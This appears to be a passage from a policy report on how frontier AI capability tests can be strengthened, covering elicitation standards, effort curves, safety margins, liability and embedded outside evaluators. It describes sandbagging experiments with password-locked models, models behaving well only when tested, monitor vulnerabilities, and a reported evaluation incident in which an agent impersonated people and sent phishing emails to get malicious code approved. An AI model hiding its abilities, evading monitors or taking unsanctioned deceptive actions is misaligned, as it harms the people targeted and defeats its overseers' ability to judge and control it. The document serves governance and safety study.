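The second condition is not always met. Informed readers of the GPT-5.3-Codex documents learned that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, which is a good reason to be less confident in its conclusion. OpenAI published system cards before SB 53 existed, so it might have revealed this without the law. The law added the threat of a penalty if OpenAI departed from its framework. SB 53 is therefore not pure theatre, but its effect here is small for a law about catastrophic risk.

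The claim that disclosure rules change only paperwork is strongest for evaluations that nobody builds, because SB 53 gives a developer no direct reason to build one unless the developer has committed to it in its own framework. The claim is weaker for poor elicitation if developers describe their methods, but in spring 2025 none of the three most open companies described theirs in full.

After a first penalty under SB 53 for breaking a framework, other developers would have to decide whether to test more carefully or promise less. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders could see which they had chosen by scoring the frameworks again and comparing the results with the 2025 median of 18%.

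## Rules on how tests are carried out

SB 53 lets developers decide how much effort to put into testing, so a company can comply fully and still produce weak evidence. A regulator could leave the testing to developers but require a minimum level of effort or penalize weak tests.

### A required level of elicitation

The EU Code sets such a minimum by requiring developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to at least match the elicitation of likely misusers. If the criminals in the invented example could retry undetected, the developer would have to report a score closer to 62% than to 18%.

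Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore cannot defend making only one attempt by pointing out that its competitors did the same. A recital accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk. That makes sense for a model that can barely write working code, but a weak test of a capable model will rarely be conclusive.

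A regulator could start by comparing what developers report, though the number of attempts they allow varies widely. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI reported 12 attempts at hacking challenges and Google DeepMind 10 to 50 in its cyber tests. A model that solves a task once in 20 tries on average has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

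A regulator could settle more by rerunning the test. If its engineers scored 62% with a harness that was already public when the developer scored 18%, the developer could hardly claim to have worked at the forefront. The European Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how providers must give that access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

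The elicitation duty does not cover the lighter tests that signatories run throughout a model's life, partly to decide when it needs a fuller assessment. If one of these tests is weak, an improved version of the model could go without a full assessment for some time, although every model must have one before it goes on the market. The duty also does not address dangers for which the developer has no test.

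Strong elicitation can be dangerous. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, summarises an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about its cyber evaluations in late July. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour. A rule that requires developers to give models more tools and fewer safeguards during tests should also require them to isolate those tests better.

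### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Another legal summary, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, dates the requests to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, had received the safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

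Mondaq lists the subjects as safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked what access companies give to outside evaluators. Neither description mentions elicitation, though a question about how a company evaluates safety could easily include it.

Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how external evaluations should be done. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not specify what this means in practice. The Commission's guidance could fill that gap. The term "state of the art" needs similar guidance. The Commission's preliminary view on AI agents offers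 one clue, because it cites the Code's duty to match a model's expected use. A developer whose customers will give the model a browser and a terminal should presumably test it with both.

There appears to be no public decision yet on whether any developer's elicitation was good enough. The European Commission describes private technical dialogues with companies as its "first tool of choice", so it may correct weak tests without outsiders learning about it.

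### Curves of score against effort

A regulator doesn't have to choose the right number of attempts if the developer publishes scores for many numbers. In the invented example, the model always solves five tasks, solves forty others one time in ten and refuses the last five. After k independent attempts, its expected number of solved tasks is

5 + 40 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

The table also shows a version of the model that does not refuse, assuming it would always solve those last five tasks.

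| Attempts per task | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With refusals | 18% | 32% | 62% | 87% | 90% |
| Without refusals | 28% | 42% | 72% | 97% | 100% |

If the system card contained only the first two scores in the top row, readers would see that the score was still rising steeply and that the developer had not found its limit. The score passes the 50% threshold at the seventh attempt. The curve also takes fairly little work to produce, because a developer that makes 30 attempts at each task can calculate the scores for every smaller number of attempts from the same data.

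The top row levels off at 90%, but only because the model keeps refusing five tasks. A flat curve means that more of the same effort won't help, not that the model has reached the limit of its ability. Glazunov and Brand expected Meta's bare prompt to level off at about half the score that the same model reached with better tools. A developer should therefore publish a curve for each serious method it tried, or at least say what it changed when the curve went flat.

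Curves can also be flat at the start. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average, the chance of at least one success is 3% after 30 attempts and 63% after a thousand. An attacker who can automate the attempts and recognise a success might well make a thousand.

For propensity tests, developers could measure effort by the number of scenario drafts they try. A developer that claims its model does not blackmail people could plot the highest blackmail rate found so far against the number of drafts. The plot would at least show whether the developer had searched for bad behaviour or stopped at the first draft that gave a reassuring result.

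The Code does not require developers to publish such curves. But developers must explain in the Model Report how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for a curve.

### Hiding a skill to see whether testers find it

Testers can also measure how good their method is. Someone gives a model a skill, trains it to hide the skill, and counts how often a test team that does not know the answer finds the skill. That rate estimates the method's power, which is q₁ in Kaur's formula for the value of a clean result.

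Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran an experiment of this kind, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. (Sandbagging means a model conceals what it can do.) One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise their score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives.

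A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbagging models but missed the other, and it wrongly suspected all three models that were not sandbagging.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

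Training was much better at bringing out the hidden skill than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, which prompting had not done reliably. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made them look as if they had been sandbagging. A developer that only needs to know how dangerous a model could become may not care why its score rose.

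However, the example had to come from the same task. Examples from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. A developer that relies on a "helpful-only" model to show its full ability may therefore underestimate the model. The need for an example from the same task is also a problem for tests of the worst dangers, because the developer may have no correct example or may not want to create one.

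Taylor and colleagues warn that their ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates. The main game had two sandbaggers, and a method that detected both could still have a true detection rate of only 22%, using a 95% confidence bound. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, a team would have to detect 29 out of 29.

### Whether planted skills resemble natural ones

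A password-locked model has been trained to hide a skill it still has in full. Taylor and colleagues think such a model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities because of goals it developed in training. The password-locked model could also be harder to catch, because it never had to reason about sandbagging, while a model that decides to sandbag by reasoning may reveal the plan in its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues' tests had clear correct answers, and hiding a skill may be easier in open-ended work.

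Kaur warns that if the real model recognises that it is being tested and the practice model does not, the success rate measured on the practice model will be too high for the real one. A clean result will then be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

Most under-elicitation probably comes from ordinary problems, such as a missing debugger or too few attempts, rather than from sandbagging. A developer can measure it by testing a model whose ability others have already demonstrated. For example, 20 attempts with Meta's prompt brought out only about a fifth of the ability on buffer overflows that GPT-4 Turbo later showed with Naptime. This check uses a natural skill, but it works only after somebody has found a better way to elicit it.

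A regulator could require developers to report both kinds of check, along with the false alarms. Kaur includes both rates in her proposed minimum for reporting a clean result and wants developers to name the model they used for comparison. The regulator should also compare the hours spent looking for planted skills with the hours spent on the real test, because a team that finds a planted skill in 160 hours may miss the same skill in a real test if it has only 30 hours before the release date.

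Calibration covers elicitation and, if the planted behaviour is a bad tendency, parts of the scenario. But someone has to choose what to plant, and they won't choose a danger that nobody at the company has thought about.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

A developer using a safety margin acts before the measured score reaches the danger level. If the danger level is 50% and the developer thinks a determined user could get at most twice the score it measured, it should strengthen its safeguards when the measured score reaches 25%.

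The invented score of 18% is below the 25% limit, but with only 50 tasks, its uncertainty range goes up to about 31%. A careful developer would apply the limit to the top of the range and would therefore have to act. With 500 tasks and the same score, the range would be roughly 15% to 22%, and the model would pass. Adding tasks reduces statistical uncertainty, but it does not change how much better a determined user could do.

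That second part is usually a guess. Samwald and colleagues suggest one way to improve it, since the Code's margin must account for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". On RE-Bench, METR got about 2.4 times Anthropic's score from the same model, though effort may not explain the whole gap. A developer with that record could divide the danger level by 2.4 and act at 21%.

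The invented model would still pass with its score of 18%, and ten attempts would still raise that score to 62%. To catch it, the developer would have needed a margin of a factor of about 2.8, which means acting at 18%. Allowing for the whole jump from 0.02 to 0.71 that Glazunov and Brand found with Naptime would have required a factor of about 35, which means acting at 1.4%. Any success at all would then count as an alarm. Margins are useful for moderate errors, but a developer with a very poor method needs to improve the method itself.

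Safety margins also depend on a measurable danger level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that their thresholds often used words such as "severe". A limit set at half the danger level can't be calculated if that level is defined only as "severe". A developer could also cancel out a wide margin by raising the danger level, so a regulator would have to monitor both the margin and the level.

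### Safeguards unless danger is ruled out

Under most company policies, a model gets stronger safeguards when tests show that it is dangerous. A regulator could reverse this burden of proof and require the safeguards until the developer has ruled out the danger, so a developer that had not run the tests would have to keep them.

OpenAI has taken this approach voluntarily. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as "High" for cyber risk as a precaution. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Because the company had not waited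 for a definite finding, the stricter controls had by then been in place for more than three weeks.

The drawback is that some safe models get safeguards they do not need. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and each model goes through two independent test campaigns. Each campaign detects the capability in 90% of dangerous models and falsely detects it in 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models without safeguards | Safe models with unneeded safeguards |
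|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if both campaigns find the capability | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards unless both campaigns find nothing | 0.1 | 17.1 |

The second rule prevents 1.8 more dangerous releases and causes 16.2 more false alarms. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as restricting a safe one. That seems clearly true for help with a pandemic pathogen. It is less clear for ordinary hacking, because people who defend networks need many of the same abilities as attackers. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, and some of those requests will come from defenders.

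Reversing the burden also rewards better tests. If a weak method finds the capability in 20% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, two clean campaigns would still leave a 7% chance that the model is dangerous, and a developer would have to keep the safeguards if the regulator required a chance below 1%. With the strong method, two clean campaigns lower the chance to about 0.1%. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to use the strong method, provided the regulator can tell the two methods apart, perhaps from calibration results.

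The rule can give developers a reason to build tests that don't yet exist, which the other measures discussed so far cannot. If an untested model had to carry the same safeguards as a dangerous one, and customers valued the two equally, the developer in the earlier economic example would pay up to $30 million for a test instead of avoiding it. But the regulator has to name the danger first. It can't ask a developer to rule out a harm that nobody has imagined, and requiring developers to rule out every harm would restrict every model permanently.

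Samwald and colleagues already put part of the burden on the developer. Before proceeding, signatories must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For the invented developer, a public tool that allows unlimited retries would be one such condition.

A developer that accepts safeguards as a precaution no longer needs to find out whether the model is really dangerous, so the public may learn less from a precautionary label than from a thorough test. The label also has to lead to actual safeguards, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the label had done so.

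### Liability for harm

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its model causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, this reduces what the company gains from not knowing about a danger. The effect can apply whether the company tested badly, chose a soft scenario or never built the test, because it pays for the harm in each case.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause $500 million of harm unless the developer spends $20 million on fixing it. Without a test, the developer expects to pay $50 million in damages. A strong test costs $5 million and detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, for a total expected cost of $11.8 million. A weak test costs $1 million and detects one 20% of the time, for a total expected cost of $41.4 million. The developer therefore chooses the strong test without a regulator having to define "state of the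 art".

Under a negligence rule, a court would have to define proper care, so the case could depend on whether ten attempts were normal practice at the time. Published effort curves and calibration results would help the court decide that.

Liability for harm caused during tests can also discourage strong testing. California's suit against OpenAI concerns an attack on Hugging Face that happened during a cyber evaluation. Other developers might respond by isolating their tests better, but they might also give models fewer tools and less freedom, and so learn less about what those models can do.

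The argument for liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in the example could pay at most $50 million, its expected damages without a test would fall to $5 million. Its total expected cost would be $5.4 million with the weak test and $7.3 million with the strong one, so not testing would be cheapest.

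## Letting outsiders choose the tests and checking results in use

Minimum standards and liability still leave the developer in charge of its own tests. Outsiders, who have no product to launch, could choose which harm to test for, write the tasks and decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. But they can test only what the developer gives them access to, which is why much of the debate about outside testing is about access.

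### Checking the developer's tests or designing new ones

An auditor checking the invented developer's work would rerun the fifty intrusion tasks, get about 18% again and confirm that the system card is accurate. An evaluator designing a new test might study the professional gang instead and find a danger the developer never looked for, but would not notice if the developer had misreported its own score.

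METR has both tested a model for Anthropic and reviewed the company's risk reports. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) ran five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research. It said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it looks for weaknesses in the company's own argument. After reviewing one section of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

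*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors both verify a company's claims and define their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who accepts the company's approach will miss whatever that approach misses.

### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the invented developer.

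| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | With ten attempts per task, the model scores 62% |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The team ran the ten-attempt version and left it out of the system card |
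| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to the models and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | An employee proposed the study of the gang and a manager rejected it |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | The company secretly runs a copy of the model without safeguards |

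An AAL-1 auditor can run private tests that the developer has never seen, but usually only on the one system the company has put forward. A clean result may be correct for that system while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. The paper calls this portfolio blindness. It also warns that AAL-1 will miss intentional concealment and capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation.

AAL-2 can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but probably not a careful fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, because the auditor can examine any system or decision. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. The paper compares AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty.

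In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. The paper recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It suggested that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

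The levels mainly describe how much the auditor can see and how hard the auditor would be to fool. An AAL-4 team could prove that the company had hidden nothing and still never think of the gang.

### Where outsiders and developers disagreed

Outside testers have found that elicitation, such as giving a model tools, can change its results. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model scored below human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some instances when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. It also completed 90% of the cyber tasks for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level.

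The clearest numerical disagreement is still the one on RE-Bench, where METR got 0.51 from a model that scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it. A more recent disagreement is smaller, but its cause is easier to identify. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR put the figure at 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

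METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are statistically compatible. But the choice of models can make a much larger difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up at all. Outsiders could correct for this only because Anthropic showed them the unreleased models.

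METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute concerns the sixth of the seven steps, and rerunning the tests might not have settled it.

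Outsiders are sometimes less alarmed than insiders. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is different from the whole company's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. President Trump then presented the voluntary White House accord, which encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report.

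Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms; SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

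OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them will examine choices that a disclosure rule would not cover. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities and design its own elicitation experiments within that run.

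Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms for Transluce are the most fully public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a board committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

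It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. That list could be very useful, because it would show some of the tests that outsiders wanted to run but could not. The registries discussed so far would not record such tests.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces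 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it does not meet the pledge.

Much of this is still a plan. Transluce cannot finish before January 2027, and Apollo's four months will take longer. METR has completed an 11-week study at Anthropic, the source of the 1.9 figure, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

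### Evidence that only the evaluator can see

That study also shows how hard it is for evaluators to share what they know with the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that its researchers could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

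His reason may well be sound, but readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will struggle to tell these motives apart when a document is both embarrassing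 and commercially valuable.

### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Both still depend on the companies for access, and companies also give METR free use of their models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does not count evaluators as independent if they hold equity in the company. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it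 would still profit if Anthropic did well.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five firms would test the invented model in different ways and get scores of 18%, 30%, 45%, 55% and 62%. A developer that knows their usual methods can hire the firm that will get 18%. If a regulator picked a firm at random, the expected score would be 42%, with a 40% chance of exceeding the 50% threshold.

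Readers of evaluation reports have often been unable to check whether the evaluator had a conflict of interest. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.15 for information about how the company chose and paid the auditors, and 0.35 for information about access and resources. Only three reports gave any information on selection or pay, and all three were developers' own papers. The reports from METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute gave none. The scores measure what the reports described, so a report by an evaluator with no conflict of interest would still get 0 if it left the subject out.

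*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, earn money from more than one source and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would pay the auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would make it harder to buy a favourable audit, though the new body would need its own experts.

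### Too little time and too few people

METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its capability tests, half the EU Code's usual minimum. Longer access would let testers build a better harness and read more transcripts, but it could also delay the release.

Embedding evaluators gives them more time. If Apollo's six researchers work full time for four months, they will have roughly 4,000 person-hours, compared with the 160 that the team in the sandbagging experiment had before its first verdict. But they also have far more to examine than that team's five models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly argued that METR's six people at Anthropic would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the company's documents. He compared them with the resident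 teams of examiners at large banks.

Both companies also rely on the same small group of specialists, including METR, so they could overlook the same harms. So could the developers that all use SecureBio's tests. Suppose each of three evaluators has an even chance of thinking of a certain harm. All three will miss it one time in eight if they think independently, but one time in two if they have read the same papers and always think alike.

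A regulator could reduce this overlap by reserving some places for people from other fields. A detective who has investigated criminal gangs, for example, might suggest the missing study. Accreditation could exclude such people if it requires training in the usual methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that lead auditors hire subcontractors for specialist subjects, which would let the detective contribute without learning to run an AI evaluation.

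### What car regulators did about laboratory tests

Even a good outside test before release may not show how a system behaves in use. Car emissions regulators faced this problem when laboratory results diverged from what the same cars emitted on the road. Manufacturers knew the laboratory procedure and could tune a car to do well on it without breaking any rule, while Volkswagen cheated outright. Regulators responded by adding road tests and on-board measurement.

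A stricter laboratory limit would not have been enough. Suppose a car emits 80 units per kilometre in the laboratory and 320 on the road (these figures are hypothetical). If the regulator cuts the laboratory limit to 40, engineers may meet it by tuning the car more closely to the test procedure, leaving road emissions at 320. The official figure would improve, but road emissions would now be eight times the laboratory figure instead of four. A limit on road emissions gives engineers a reason to reduce the pollution people breathe.

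For AI, the closest thing to a road test is running the model inside the real product, with the tools customers use, on tasks drawn from real work. The equivalent of on-board measurement is software that monitors a sample of real sessions. Suppose the invented developer finds in testing that its model hides a mistake once in 10,000 tasks. After release, its monitor detects a hidden mistake once in 4,000 tasks. The developer plants known cases and learns that the monitor catches only half of them, so the true rate is about once in 2,000, five times the rate in the test. It could then assume a similar gap when it tests its next model.

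Monitoring models in use would also help with those that recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested is like a car that runs cleanly only in the laboratory, and a good enough monitor should detect the difference in real use.

Monitors have weaknesses too, so outsiders should test them as well as the models. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had found a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers, and it revised its earlier assessment of one chemical and biological risk for the worse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on the personal blog ai.rud.is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes a separate exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's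 internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

The comparison with cars does not hold for rare harms. A car pollutes on every trip, so a regulator can learn a lot by measuring a few cars. A model might give dangerous help with a weapon once in many millions of conversations, and the person asking will try to make the request look innocent.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and bounties

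An incident can reveal a missing test that no audit would have suggested, as the attack on Hugging Face did for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught that incident by testing the final version of a model before release, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Checks on models in use therefore have to begin when the company first uses a model internally.

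Employees can reveal choices that leave no other evidence. If a manager rejected the study of the gang in a meeting, only someone who was there can report it, and that person may be afraid to. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid.

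*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes paying whistleblowers at AAL-4 for exposing computing power that a company has not accounted for. A developer or regulator could also offer a bounty for exposing weak elicitation. Suppose the invented developer promises $50,000 to anyone who gets its model above 50% on a fresh set of intrusion tasks. Someone who allowed the model ten attempts per task would probably win, and the developer would learn that its 18% was far too low. A bounty works less well for propensity tests, since an entrant could win with a scenario as contrived as the one in the blackmail study. Inviting the public to try to elicit biological weapons capabilities would be reckless.

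These methods usually find a problem after people have started using the model. If a model handles a million tasks a day and causes a certain harm once in ten million, the first case will occur after about ten days on average. Discovering a problem this way may be acceptable when the model sometimes deletes a file, because the developer can restore the file and correct the model, but it is unacceptable when the model can help someone start a pandemic. A developer that has released the model for download also cannot recall the copies.
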